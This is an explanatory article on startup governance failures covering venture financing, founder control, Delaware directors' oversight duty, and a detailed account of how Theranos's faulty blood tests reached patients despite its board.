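# Governance Failures at Hypergrowth Startups: Theranos, FTX, Uber and Frontier AI Developers

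## How fast-growing private companies are governed

A hypergrowth startup is a young company whose customers, staff or valuation multiply within a few years, usually with money from outside investors. Most startups fail, and most of these failures harm few people beyond the company's investors and staff. But the founders of Theranos, FTX and Uber each took serious risks with other people's health, savings or safety, and few people inside or outside the companies had the power to stop them.

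Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, sold blood tests that it said needed only a few drops from a fingertip. It raised about $900 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the technology did not work as Holmes described. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

FTX ran an exchange on which customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Sam Bankman-Fried started it in 2019, and within three years investors valued it at more than $30 billion. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

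Uber's app matches passengers with drivers. By 2016 investors valued the company at more than $60 billion. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive in 2017, under pressure from investors, after scandals over sexual harassment, the evasion of regulators and the alleged theft of a competitor's trade secrets. Unlike Theranos and FTX, Uber survived, and it went public in 2019.

### Funding rounds and preferred stock

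A startup's founders first issue themselves common stock, or ordinary shares, for a nominal sum. Banks rarely lend to a company with no profits and few assets to seize, so founders raise money by selling part of the company. Friends and wealthy individuals often put in the first money. Larger sums come later from venture capital (VC) firms, which pool money from pension funds, endowments and other investors, spread it over many startups, and expect a few large successes to make up for the rest.

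These companies raise money in rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. In *Startup Governance*, Pollman (2019) puts the usual gap between rounds at twelve to twenty-four months. In each round the company issues new shares at a price agreed with investors, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. Industry figures that Pollman cites show founders and employees owning the whole company at the start, about 70% after the small "seed" round, and about 38% by Series C. Raising money in stages also gives investors leverage, because they can refuse to fund the next round if the company disappoints them.

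Investors usually buy preferred stock. If the company is sold or winds up, they get their money before common shareholders do, and if it does well, they can convert their shares into common stock. These terms can matter a lot. The payments company Square, for example, sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each in its Series E round, for $150 million. It promised those investors at least $15.46 a share in a sale or liquidation, ahead of every other shareholder, and at least $18.56 a share if it went public. Square then went public at $9, a price at which it takes slightly more than two common shares to provide $18.56 for each preferred share. The Series E investors did receive extra shares, which diluted the stakes of everyone without such a promise.

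A startup's headline valuation normally multiplies the price of the newest, best-protected shares by the total number of shares, including those of employees who have no protection, which is one reason to read it with care. Theranos's $9 billion valuation was calculated this way. Preferred stock doesn't help much either when a company turns out to be worth nothing, because its holders have the right to be paid first but there is no money to pay them.

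### Who elects the board, and how founders keep control

A board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, approves large decisions such as a new funding round or a sale, and oversees how managers run the business. Mondaq reports that in April 2026 a Delaware judge upheld a board's dismissal of a long-serving and very successful chief executive, and emphasized that directors may act on credible risks before any harm occurs.

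Shareholders elect the board, but in a startup the vote mostly carries out an existing agreement. The contracts for each funding round set the number of seats and allocate them to groups such as the common shareholders and the Series A investors. Investors tend to gain seats with every round. In one sample that Pollman cites, founders held 34% of board seats after the first VC round and 21% after the second. In a separate survey of 212 startups, only half of founders were still chief executive by the third year.

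Founder control, meaning a founder's power to prevail over directors and investors, is therefore the exception among startups, and founders of the most sought-after companies are the ones who get it. The simplest way is through shares with extra votes. Airbnb, while still private, had one class of common stock with ten votes a share and another with one. With these two classes, a founder who holds all the ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else by owning just over one eleventh of the company's shares, or about 9%. In one study of about a hundred private companies, about thirty had shares with extra votes around 2016. Nine of the ten most highly valued private technology companies had them in October 2015, and at the tenth a founder had extra votes on the board.

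A founder can also bargain for the right to fill board seats, as Kalanick did at Uber. Some founders get their way because nobody uses the existing powers to check them. Investors competing to fund the next big company have reason to avoid a reputation for confronting founders. *Adventure Capital* (Pollman, 2024), a history of venture finance and the law around it, reports that none of the well-known VC firms that financed FTX took a board seat.

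The usual remedy is an independent director, who is neither an executive nor an investor's representative and has no material tie to management. On many startup boards neither founders nor investors have a majority, so an independent director can cast the deciding vote. The other outside directors are mostly venture investors, who have obligations to both the startup and their own fund. They may also have little time for each company. In a 2018 count, 24 of them each sat on nine or more technology startup boards, and one sat on eighteen.

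Formally independent directors can still defer to a founder. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that a Delaware judge halted a plan to preserve two founders' voting control of Cloudflare, a publicly traded internet company. The judge found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the special committee in charge had acted to appease the founders. In another Delaware case, described in Business Law Today's *Current Month (August 2026)*, a founder seized his co-founder's shares in retaliation for a request to appoint independent directors.

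Larger boards delegate some work to committees. The audit committee chooses the outside accountants who check the company's books, reviews the results with them, and receives complaints about the accounts. Its value depends on its independence from the chief executive, because accountants whom the chief executive can dismiss have a reason to avoid pressing difficult questions.

### The oversight duty

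Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware judges decide what directors owe the company, wherever it does business. (FTX's main trading company, an Antigua and Barbuda corporation, was an exception.) *Back to Basics* (Will, 2026), a speech by a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, reduces these obligations to two. Directors must be loyal, putting the company and its shareholders first, and they must be careful, informing themselves before they decide. Under the "business judgment rule", judges presume that directors acted properly and don't assess whether the decision was wise. They look further only if they have reason to doubt the directors' loyalty, good faith or preparation. Will argues that directors would stop taking risks if they had to defend every failed decision in court.

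That deals with decisions but leaves open the case of directors who decided nothing because nobody told them anything. Allen (1996) addressed this problem in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health care company, had gone through a four-year investigation into alleged lawbreaking by its employees, and shareholders sued the directors for letting it happen. The oversight duty originated in Allen's opinion. Directors must set up a system for reporting serious risks and must respond to warnings. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) quotes the opinion's requirement that the system be "in concept and design adequate" to bring the right information to the board in time. But Allen also made liability very hard to establish, requiring a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.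 The Delaware Supreme Court repeated those words when it endorsed the doctrine in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006).

The Delaware Supreme Court gave directors' duty of oversight some force in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder suit over a listeria outbreak at the ice cream company Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 the contamination killed three people, and the company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off over a third of its workers. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court revived it. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the allegations that mattered: the board had no committee for food safety and no procedure for bringing food safety concerns to the directors. Managers may well have been handling food safety among themselves, but the board needed its own way to learn about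 a risk so central to a food maker that the judges called it "mission critical".

*Marchand* let the suit proceed but did not hold anyone liable. The case came to trial only in March 2026, and it was the first oversight claim of this type to complete a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). The directors' testimony about their reporting system raised doubts in the courtroom, but a result in their favor was still highly probable, according to the same analysis.

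The main obstacle for shareholders is having to show bad faith, which Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) explains as a conscious dereliction of duty, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. They must also allege fairly extreme facts before they can question any director under oath. A suit over the Boeing door panel that blew out in mid-flight in January 2024 failed at this stage in August 2026. As Wachtell Lipton (2026) notes, Boeing's board had created a safety committee after the two 737 MAX crashes, and the law requires a good-faith effort rather than a good result. This rule is sensible for judges, but it also allows a board to satisfy the law with a committee that fails to prevent the next accident.

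Some oversight claims against directors do go forward. In 2026 Delaware judges held that ignoring clear warnings of sexual misconduct can breach the duty of oversight (Akin Gump, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, 2026). Sidley (2026) describes a suit following a bankruptcy in which the claim that directors never built an adequate compliance system survived. Sultanian's *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (2026) places bad investments outside the duty. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis found in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026) that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026. The threat of a suit is weaker still at startups because the people involved mostly avoid court. A failed company has little left to fight over, and founders and investors expect to deal with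 one another again.

### The three lines model

A board that meets a few times a year can act only on the information it receives. Many large companies organize the flow of bad news with the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version in 2020. First, operating teams manage the risks of their own work. Second, a risk function, whose staff do not answer to the people taking the risks, identifies risks and challenges what the operating teams do. Third, internal audit, an in-house team that reports to the board and not only to management, tests whether the controls of the first two lines work.

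Suppose a product team at a payments company wants to launch a new transfer service on Monday. A risk officer finds that the identity check accepts forged documents and objects. If the officer works for the head of product, whose bonus depends on the launch, the objection probably goes no further. If the officer answers to a chief risk officer who can go to the board, the company may still launch on Monday, but the chief executive has to overrule the objection openly and the directors can ask why. Some months later, internal audit examines whether the team fixed the identity check as promised and reports to the audit committee.

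Formal governance takes money and time. Growth pressure, the push from investors, rivals or pay to expand or release products before controls are ready, discourages companies from spending either on it. Young companies mostly do without it. Pollman observes that early boards invest little in compliance, which is reasonable while nobody knows whether the product will work, and cites a study in which companies took about six years on average to take governance seriously. This becomes a problem when a company gains customers before then.

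### What the law asks of public companies only

A company that lists its shares on an American stock exchange must publish accounts checked by an outside auditor, report regularly on its business and risks, and maintain an audit committee of independent directors. Most listed companies also need a majority of independent directors on the full board. A company does not have to follow these rules just because it is large. Delaware law requires a board but, as *Adventure Capital* points out, the board can have a single director, who need not be independent, and no committees. Investors in a private company can bargain for audited accounts, and many do, but the public has no right to see them.

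Private companies also avoid scrutiny from people who make a living finding fault with public ones, such as short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Fraud law still applies to them, and prosecutors used it against Holmes and Bankman-Fried, but fraud cases usually come after the damage is done.

Before 2012, federal law required a company with more than $10 million in assets to start reporting like a public one when 500 people held a class of its shares. Startups that paid their staff in stock could reach that limit quickly. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 holders, or 500 who do not meet the law's tests of wealth or financial expertise, and stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. As a result, a startup could have thousands of employees who owned shares and still disclose almost nothing.

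The Act was one of several causes. American stock market debuts had already fallen from an average of 310 a year in 1980–2000 to 99 a year in 2001–2012, according to *Adventure Capital*. The paper also points to cheaper access to private money, more takeovers and the cost of complying with the rules for public companies. Some founders like the freedom of staying private. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the company would probably make decisions "that public market investors would view very strangely", and gave this as a reason to stay private.

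### Where the evidence comes from

Because these companies disclose so little, outsiders usually learn of a failure through a leak or a legal action, as Pollman notes, and nobody knows how many failures never surface. Each source also has a weakness. Criminal trials test evidence under oath, but they settle whether a particular person committed a particular crime, not why the board missed it. Civil complaints give more detail about boards and investors, but they present only one side's account, and most cases settle before anyone tests it. Bankruptcy reports draw on a company's internal records, but the new managers who write them have an interest in blaming their predecessors. Inspectors and crash investigators know their subject well but seldom look far beyond it. Journalists and former employees often speak up first, but they see only part of what happened and sometimes have a grievance.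 Statistical studies cover thousands of startups but can count only the misconduct that somebody caught. Companies' own policies, which make up much of the public record on AI developers, are weak evidence of whether a company will keep its promises when doing so would delay a launch.

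## Why investors accept founder control and high risk

The investors in Theranos, FTX and Uber stood to lose a great deal of money, and some had the contractual power to intervene, yet they acted late or not at all. Legal scholars have two rival theories of how VC firms behave. According to the older theory, VC firms restrain founders who are tempted to misuse investors' money. According to the newer one, VC firms want more risk than founders do and reward founders for taking it.

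### The monitor model

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) calls the older theory the monitor model. William Sahlman set out its core in 1990, other economists extended it, and Ronald Gilson brought it to legal scholars in 2003. The model starts from two problems. Before investing, a VC firm knows less than the founder about whether the product will work, and if it offers everyone the same terms, founders with weak companies will be the most eager to accept. After it invests, the founder may slack off or spend the money on perks.

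The usual terms of a venture investment address both problems. Founders take low salaries and keep a large block of shares, so they get rich only if the company succeeds. Each funding round comes with milestones for the next, so a founder who misses them may run out of money. Preferred stock leaves the founder little in a disappointing sale, which should deter founders who privately expect one. A board seat lets a VC firm examine the accounts, ask questions and, once investors have a majority, replace the founder.

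Sahlman and Gilson both noticed that these terms give founders a reason to gamble. A founder's common stock pays nothing until the preferred stockholders have their money back, and after that its value has no upper limit. Like a stock option, it is therefore worth more when the range of possible outcomes is wider. Both scholars expected VC firms to prevent such gambling through active monitoring.

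Monitoring seems to add value. One study cited by Broughman and Wansley found causal evidence that VC firms improve companies' performance by replacing founders. But VC firms appear to be monitoring less. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startup boards that VC firms controlled after the Series A round fell from 37.3% to 10.1%. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founders had lost the chief executive's job within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. These samples differ, and a survey of 212 startups cited by Pollman found much higher turnover, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Founders Fund, a VC firm led by Peter Thiel, has announced that it does not replace founders.

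The most common explanation is that money poured into venture capital and VC firms competed for deals by asking for less control. Bill Gurley, a partner at the VC firm Benchmark, said investors were afraid of "losing the next big one". The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda question why VC firms would compete by giving up control when they could compete on price. If monitoring makes companies more valuable, a VC firm that monitors can afford to pay more for its shares, which founders should like.

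### Power-law returns

Broughman and Wansley start from the fact that venture fund returns follow a power law, meaning that a handful of investments produce most of the gains. Chris Dixon, a partner at the VC firm Andreessen Horowitz, published data from one large institution that had invested in many venture funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds had more investments that returned over ten times the money, but also more that lost money. The data come from only one institution, but hardly anyone in the industry disputes the general pattern.

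A fund that puts equal amounts into twenty startups, loses everything on nineteen and makes sixty times its money on the last has tripled in value. A startup that grows into a modestly profitable business adds little to such a fund's returns. The partners' pay also encourages them to take risks, because a VC firm typically keeps 20% of a fund's profits but does not share its losses.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the interests of founders, investors and the public can diverge. A startup can choose a safe plan that will make it worth $100 million, or a risky plan with a 5% chance of making it worth $3 billion and a 95% chance of leaving it worth nothing. On average, the risky plan is worth $150 million.

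Suppose the founder owns a fifth of the company and little else. The safe plan gives her $20 million. The risky plan gives her a 5% chance of $600 million and otherwise nothing. Broughman and Wansley model a founder's caution by valuing wealth at its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. By this measure, the risky plan is worth about $1.5 million in cash to her (0.05 × √600 is about 1.22, and 1.22 squared is about 1.5), so she should take the safe plan.

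If an investor holds equal stakes in twenty such companies, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all twenty risky plans fail is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A single success makes the group worth $3 billion, while twenty safe plans would make it worth $2 billion. The investor therefore does better with the risky plans about two times in three, and also does better on average. In practice, startups are not fully independent, since a market slump hurts many at once, so the investor's position is riskier than this calculation suggests.

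Suppose the risky plan also causes an average of $80 million in harm to people outside the company, such as customers who rely on a faulty product.

| | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the company | $100 million | $150 million |
| Average harm to outsiders | none | $80 million |
| Average value to society | $100 million | $70 million |

Society is now better off with the safe plan, but the investor still prefers the risky one. The investor's preference would change if the company had to pay for the harm, but a failed company usually has little left to pay with, and its shareholders can't lose more than they put in.

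### The risk-seeking model

In Broughman and Wansley's risk-seeking model, the VC firm wants the risky plan but needs the founder to carry it out, and a contract can't usefully require the founder to be bolder. Preferred stock is one way to address this problem. In their main example, a startup raises $20 million over two rounds. A cautious strategy is equally likely to make it worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, for an average of $33 million. A bold strategy has a 50% chance of making it worth nothing, a 25% chance of making it worth $50 million and a 25% chance of making it worth $150 million, for an average of $50 million.

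If the investors held common stock, a founder who dislikes risk would choose the cautious strategy, because it always pays her something. With preferred stock, the investors take the first $20 million. The cautious strategy then leaves nothing in two cases and $5 million or $55 million in the others, to be divided between her and the investors. The bold strategy also leaves nothing in two cases, but leaves $30 million or $130 million in the others. The cautious strategy no longer guarantees her any money, so she may as well choose the bold one. Preferred stock, which screens out weak founders in the monitor model, here encourages the remaining founders to take more risk.

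The example uses preferred stock whose holders get their money back and then share in what remains. Holders of convertible preferred stock must choose one or the other, which can sometimes give a founder a reason to be careful when the likely sale price is near the point where investors would convert. Broughman and Wansley think this makes little difference in practice, because with both types founders get nothing in a poor sale and the most in a huge one.

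Preferred stock makes the founder's position riskier, so she may reject the deal. The VC firm can persuade her to accept with benefits that mostly don't appear in the contract: job security if the company struggles, early cash if it grows, and a soft landing if it fails. Early cash comes from a secondary sale, in which investors buy some of the founder's shares during a funding round. A soft landing might be a job, money for the founder's next startup, or an "acqui-hire", in which a larger company buys the startup mainly to employ its staff. Pollman's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025) describes such arrangements as letting people "fail with honor".

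In the same example, monitoring by the VC firm raises the founder's average payout from $30 million to $31.25 million. But she also values being her own boss, and she would accept a much smaller payout if it were certain. After adjusting for both preferences, the monitoring offer is worth $14.70 million to her and the founder-friendly offer $14.74 million. When the founder-friendly firm adds a promise to buy $2 million of her shares if the first stage goes well, her average payout is still $30 million, but the offer is now worth $17.20 million to her.

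This is how Broughman and Wansley answer Lerner and Nanda. A higher share price leaves the founder with a larger stake in a gamble she is already overexposed to, while a little cash reduces her exposure. Their example uses numbers chosen to make the decision close, and they say other numbers could reverse it. The example shows that VC firms can rationally give up monitoring, but not how often this is the reason they do.

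A lawyer at a Silicon Valley firm estimated in 2021 that half of Series A and B deals included some sale of founders' shares. Founders can take money out this way while investors press them to grow faster, as at the insurance startup Zenefits. Its chief executive, Parker Conrad, recalled telling a director from Andreessen Horowitz that he planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. The director replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits let unlicensed staff sell insurance until regulators in Washington state, where doing so is a felony, began to investigate. In 2015 Conrad sold $10 million of his shares, months before the public learned that he had created software to help employees skip training that regulators required. It is unclear whether the board knew about the software when it allowed the sale.

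One company's story can't show how common this kind of growth pressure is, and outsiders can't hear what VC firms tell founders in private, so Broughman and Wansley rely partly on what investors recommend in public. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who became a venture investor, advises startups in a hurry to vet new employees less, launch products that embarrass them, and "let fires burn", meaning ignore problems that don't threaten the company soon. He adds that embarrassing should not mean "ashamed or indicted".

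The risk-seeking model assumes that founders are more cautious than their investors, but some plainly aren't. These founders don't need to be persuaded to take risks, and a VC firm that has given up its controls to attract cautious founders can't restrain reckless ones either. The model doesn't imply that VC firms want fraud, which can cost them their whole investment, but it helps explain why so few of them were in a position to notice it.

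### Conflicts between founders and investors, and among investors

Both theories mostly treat the VC firm as a single investor facing a single founder, but large startups have dozens of shareholders who want different things. Pollman divides their disputes into vertical and horizontal conflicts. Vertical conflicts are between levels of the company's hierarchy, such as when investors want to replace a founder, change the strategy or sell the company against the founder's wishes. Horizontal conflicts are among shareholders.

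In a vertical conflict between investors and a founder, refusing more money gives investors power only if the founder cannot raise it elsewhere. When private capital is plentiful, a founder can raise the next round from someone who asks fewer questions, and this is most likely at the fastest-growing companies.

Many horizontal conflicts are between preferred and common shareholders. Trados, a translation software company, had just made a record quarterly profit, but its VC investors did not expect it to become one of their big winners. One of them wrote to his partners that he was "not spending a lot of time on this investment", although he remained a director. The board sold the company for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a special bonus plan, preferred shareholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and common shareholders got nothing. A Delaware judge found that the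 directors had treated common shareholders unfairly in arranging the sale, but held that the price was fair because the common shares had no realistic prospect of being worth anything.

Preferred stockholders also have conflicts with one another. An investor who paid $20 a share will dislike a stock market listing at $18, while one who paid $2 will welcome it. At the online bank Juniper Financial, a new investor financed a round that cut the earlier investors' combined stake from 29% to 7% and their priority claim from $115 million to $15 million. The earlier investors thought they could veto the deal, but the company structured it as a merger to avoid the veto, and a court refused to stop it.

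Disagreements of this kind can determine how much risk a company takes. In March 2015 the mobile security company Good Technology turned down an $825 million offer because its board expected the company to be worth more than $1 billion after going public. Its results then disappointed and it was running short of cash. A director whose fund held both common and preferred stock urged a quick sale. A VC director whose firm held preferred stock said he wouldn't accept less than $1.5 billion, and the majority of the board kept waiting. In September the company sold for $425 million, of which common shareholders received $40 million. They sued, and the case settled for $52 million before trial. The judge had already found evidence that the directors' own interests made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary".

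Each funding round adds to these conflicts because it brings in investors who paid a different price, hold different rights and have a different deadline for getting their money out. A study of 116 private companies valued at more than $1 billion found an average of eight share classes per company. Many late investors, such as mutual funds, have no board seat and may have little interest in monitoring the company.

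Having many shareholders also weakens each one's reason to act. An investor with 5% of a company who pays for an investigation bears the whole cost and may anger the founder, but gets only 5% of the benefit. Even when several investors agree that something is wrong, those who can sell soon may prefer to keep quiet until they have. A startup's investors can therefore become least able to act together when it has the most customers to harm.

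### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Some startups take a risk that depends more on the law than on technology or customers. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for businesses in which changing the law is "a significant part of the business plan". A typical company starts selling without asking permission, either breaking a rule or relying on a doubtful reading of it. It then tries to become "too big to ban" by growing as fast as it can, often by charging less than its costs, because every new customer is also a potential political supporter. If regulators act, the company asks its users to send emails and sign petitions, and also lobbies officials directly.

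Uber did this with taxi rules. Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft of the article describes how Airbnb got many cities, including San Francisco, to change their short-term rental laws. Regulatory entrepreneurship need not involve breaking the law. A group called ResponsibleOhio spent more than $20 million on a failed ballot measure that would have legalized marijuana in Ohio and given the measure's backers the exclusive right to grow it there for recreational use.

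Breaking the law to enter a market suits investors who need a few enormous successes. Competitors who obey the law stay out, so the company may have few rivals until the rules change. Aereo, which let customers watch broadcast television online, lost a copyright case in the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November, but its investors could lose only their stakes. Airbnb, by contrast, was worth about $101 billion at the end of its first day as a public company. The founder runs a personal legal risk that the investors largely escape, because the founder gives the orders.

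Defenders of the practice point out that some rules mainly protect existing businesses, such as the strict limits many cities place on the number of taxi licenses. They also note that an official who would never listen to a small startup may listen to 20,000 of its customers. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) identifies overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in the practice. Pollman and Barry (2017), in a summary for the University of Oxford's law faculty, are more guarded, warning that these companies will generally use their political power for their own benefit and that the harm to society may be significant.

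Whether customers' support for a company is evidence against a rule depends on what the rule is for. Passengers can judge whether a ride is cheap and quick, so their support is fairly good evidence that a limit on taxi numbers serves them badly. But they can't judge how well a company checks its drivers, and patients can't tell whether a blood test is accurate. A product can therefore be very popular even when its users can't see its main danger.

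### The case for founder control

Investors concede control to founders to win deals. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, treats founder control as a source of value. According to summaries by Pollman and by Broughman and Wansley, the paper argues that control matters to founders because it lets them pursue their vision in their own way, which can make a company worth more.

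If a founder's product needs seven years of work and looks like a failure in year three, her investors can't distinguish her from a founder who is simply wrong. If they can dismiss her, they may well do so then, and if she expects this, she will choose a less ambitious project that shows results sooner. Explaining the plan better may not help, because if its merits were obvious to investors, they would probably be obvious to competitors too. On this view, some of the best companies can exist only if nobody can overrule the founder when doing so seems most sensible.

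*Principal Costs* (2017), by Goshen and Richard Squire, argues that control by investors and control by managers both have costs. Investors make mistakes, have conflicting interests and must spend effort reaching decisions together, while managers may be incompetent or serve themselves. Every company has to trade one set of costs against the other, and the best balance differs from company to company. Good Technology and Trados support this argument, since the investors' interests distorted the decision in each case. Investors in startups are also mostly professionals who choose their terms. If founder control regularly cost them more than it earned, they could insist on a lower price or put their money elsewhere.

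This serious argument shows that more investor control is not always better, but it has weaknesses even on its own terms. Protecting founders allows deluded ones to continue along with visionary ones, and the argument assumes that investors can't tell them apart. The finding that companies perform better after VC firms replace founders suggests that investors' judgment is often good enough to be useful. People also use these arguments to defend extra votes for founders of listed companies, but unhappy shareholders in those companies can at least sell their shares, which startup shareholders usually can't do.

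The larger problem is that the argument covers only founders and investors. The division of power that produces the most value for them together may still harm customers, employees or the public. In the illustration above, the risky plan remains better for the company even after the $80 million of harm to outsiders. Outsiders can also gain. If the risky plan were a new vaccine that brought them $80 million in benefits, society would want the founder to take the gamble even more than the investors did. The objection is strongest for companies whose failures can injure people or lose their savings.

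Giving power back to investors wouldn't remove this problem, because a diversified investor also prefers the risky plan. A VC firm that monitors closely will catch a founder who wastes its money, and it may well stop a fraud, but it has much less reason to stop a profitable plan that risks other people's safety. Broughman and Wansley doubt that Delaware's judges can do much about such plans either, since they rarely second-guess business strategy and intervene mainly in disputes over how shareholders split the proceeds of a sale. A patient with a wrong test result is not a shareholder, so she depends on regulators, on suing the company while it still has money, or on someone inside it who objects before the product reaches her.

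## Theranos: what the trials and inspections show

In the fall of 2013 Theranos began selling blood tests in Walgreens pharmacies and ran some of them on a machine that its laboratory staff distrusted. One patient later testified that Theranos told her she had HIV, which two further tests ruled out. Another received wrong results about her pregnancy.

Much of the sworn evidence comes from the separate criminal trials of Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and chief operating officer. Balwani joined in 2009 and ran the patient laboratory, and he and Holmes were a couple until 2016. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the federal appeals court ruling that upheld both convictions, sets out the main testimony. The trials dealt mostly with what Holmes and Balwani told other people. The fullest source on what happened inside the boardroom is *Bad Blood* (2018) by John Carreyrou,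 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who broke the story. He interviewed many former employees, some anonymously, but Holmes refused to speak to him.

### How the device reached patients

Theranos's machine, the Edison, was about the size of a desktop computer. The company developed about 300 chemical tests for small blood samples, but only 12 ever ran on the Edison. Its menu for patients listed more than 200 tests. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' commercial machines, some of which its engineers had modified to accept tiny fingertip samples.

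Theranos promised a broad range of fast blood tests long before it had a machine that could run them. The Los Angeles Times' *Theranos and CEO Elizabeth Holmes committed 'massive fraud,' SEC alleges* describes the civil complaint that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed in 2018. According to the complaint, Theranos's first analyzer could perform a single test on one sample at a time, and by 2009 the company had almost run out of money. In 2010 Holmes told executives at a pharmacy chain, evidently Walgreens, that a new analyzer could run a broad range of tests in under an hour and would be ready by the end of that year. The analyzer wasn't ready, but Walgreens signed a contract.

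Three years later the company still lacked a reliable machine and was short of money again. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, testified that he warned Holmes shortly before the launch that the tests were not ready and asked her to delay it, but she went ahead. That November Balwani told her that Theranos had $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week, so it could last about two months. The company sold new shares that winter, with the service open to the public. The timing shows how expensive a delay would have been, though it doesn't prove that Holmes launched early to raise money.

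No regulator had to approve the Edison before Theranos used it. The Food and Drug Administration reviews equipment that manufacturers sell to laboratories, but for decades it had mostly not reviewed tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. Theranos kept its machines in its own laboratory, so it needed little more than a federal laboratory certificate. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which issues these certificates, normally inspects a laboratory every two years and mainly checks whether staff follow proper procedures.

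Two routine checks should still have exposed the problem. The first is quality control, in which staff test a sample of known concentration and check whether the machine's result falls within an acceptable range. Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory straight from college, ran these checks and testified that about one in four failed. Company documents supported her account of the failure rate. Staff did not use a machine on patients if it had just failed, but Cheung reasoned that switching to another Edison did not remove whatever was causing so many failures.

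The second check, proficiency testing, compares a laboratory's results with those of other laboratories. Federal rules require a laboratory to treat the test samples as it treats patients' samples. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran the proficiency samples on commercial machines while it ran patients' samples on its own. The results it reported therefore reflected the accuracy of the commercial machines. When staff ran the same samples on both kinds of machine, Pandori saw large differences. Carreyrou also reports that when a California inspector visited in December 2013, Theranos showed her the laboratory with the commercial machines but not the one with the Edisons.

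By law, a laboratory's director is responsible for the accuracy of its results. The role is something like a risk function, but Theranos's laboratory directors answered to Holmes and Balwani. Rosendorff, who held the post until late 2014, testified that management was unwilling to do proper proficiency testing and that he felt pressure to explain away results when doctors complained. The company replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who testified that he visited the laboratory twice.

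Holmes blamed the laboratory's procedures rather than the device when bad results came to light. Kingshuk Das, whom she hired as laboratory director in March 2016, had to review the quality data for 2014 and 2015. He told her instead that the Edisons had apparently not worked "from the very beginning". His review found that the problems might have affected every patient result the machines had produced.

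Holmes and Balwani argued on appeal that former staff had given expert opinions without the scrutiny that judges must apply to expert testimony. Judge Nguyen agreed in part about the three laboratory directors, but held that all three would easily have qualified as experts and that the error was harmless. Cheung, the most junior of the witnesses, needed no expertise to know whether a machine had passed or failed. Several former employees who had worked at Theranos at different times described the same fault, and the company's own records matched their accounts, which makes it less likely that grudges explain their testimony.

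### Holmes's votes and the board

Theranos's directors once came close to removing Holmes as chief executive. Carreyrou writes that in 2008 two executives, the head of sales and the general counsel, told a director that the company's revenue forecasts had little basis. The board was then small, and its chairman was Donald Lucas, an experienced venture investor. The directors met, decided that Holmes was too inexperienced for the job, and called her in to tell her. She talked to them for about two hours, admitted mistakes and promised to change, and they let her stay. Within weeks she dismissed both executives.

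This account rests on Carreyrou's interviews. Neither jury had to decide whether it was true, because the criminal charges covered events from 2010 onward. But it fits Carreyrou's account of another director, the former Apple executive Avie Tevanian, who repeatedly asked to see the contracts behind the forecasts and resigned in late 2007 after Lucas suggested that he leave. If both accounts are right, the board had the votes to replace Holmes and had heard specific reasons to do so, but chose to trust her.

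Later boards did not have that choice, because Holmes held a special class of shares with extra votes. These gave her a majority of all votes, so she could replace any director who opposed her. According to Carreyrou, each of these shares carried a hundred votes from late 2013, and together they gave her more than 99% of the total. She lost her majority only in 2018. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) announced a settlement under which she converted her shares into ordinary ones, paid a $500,000 penalty and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. She neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

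By 2015 Theranos's directors included former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, former defense secretary William Perry, former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, and retired Marine Corps general James Mattis. Shultz had joined in 2011 and brought in several of the others. Frist had been a heart surgeon, and William Foege, another director, had led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but neither had made a career in laboratory testing. The rest had no medical background. Most of these directors were independent on paper.

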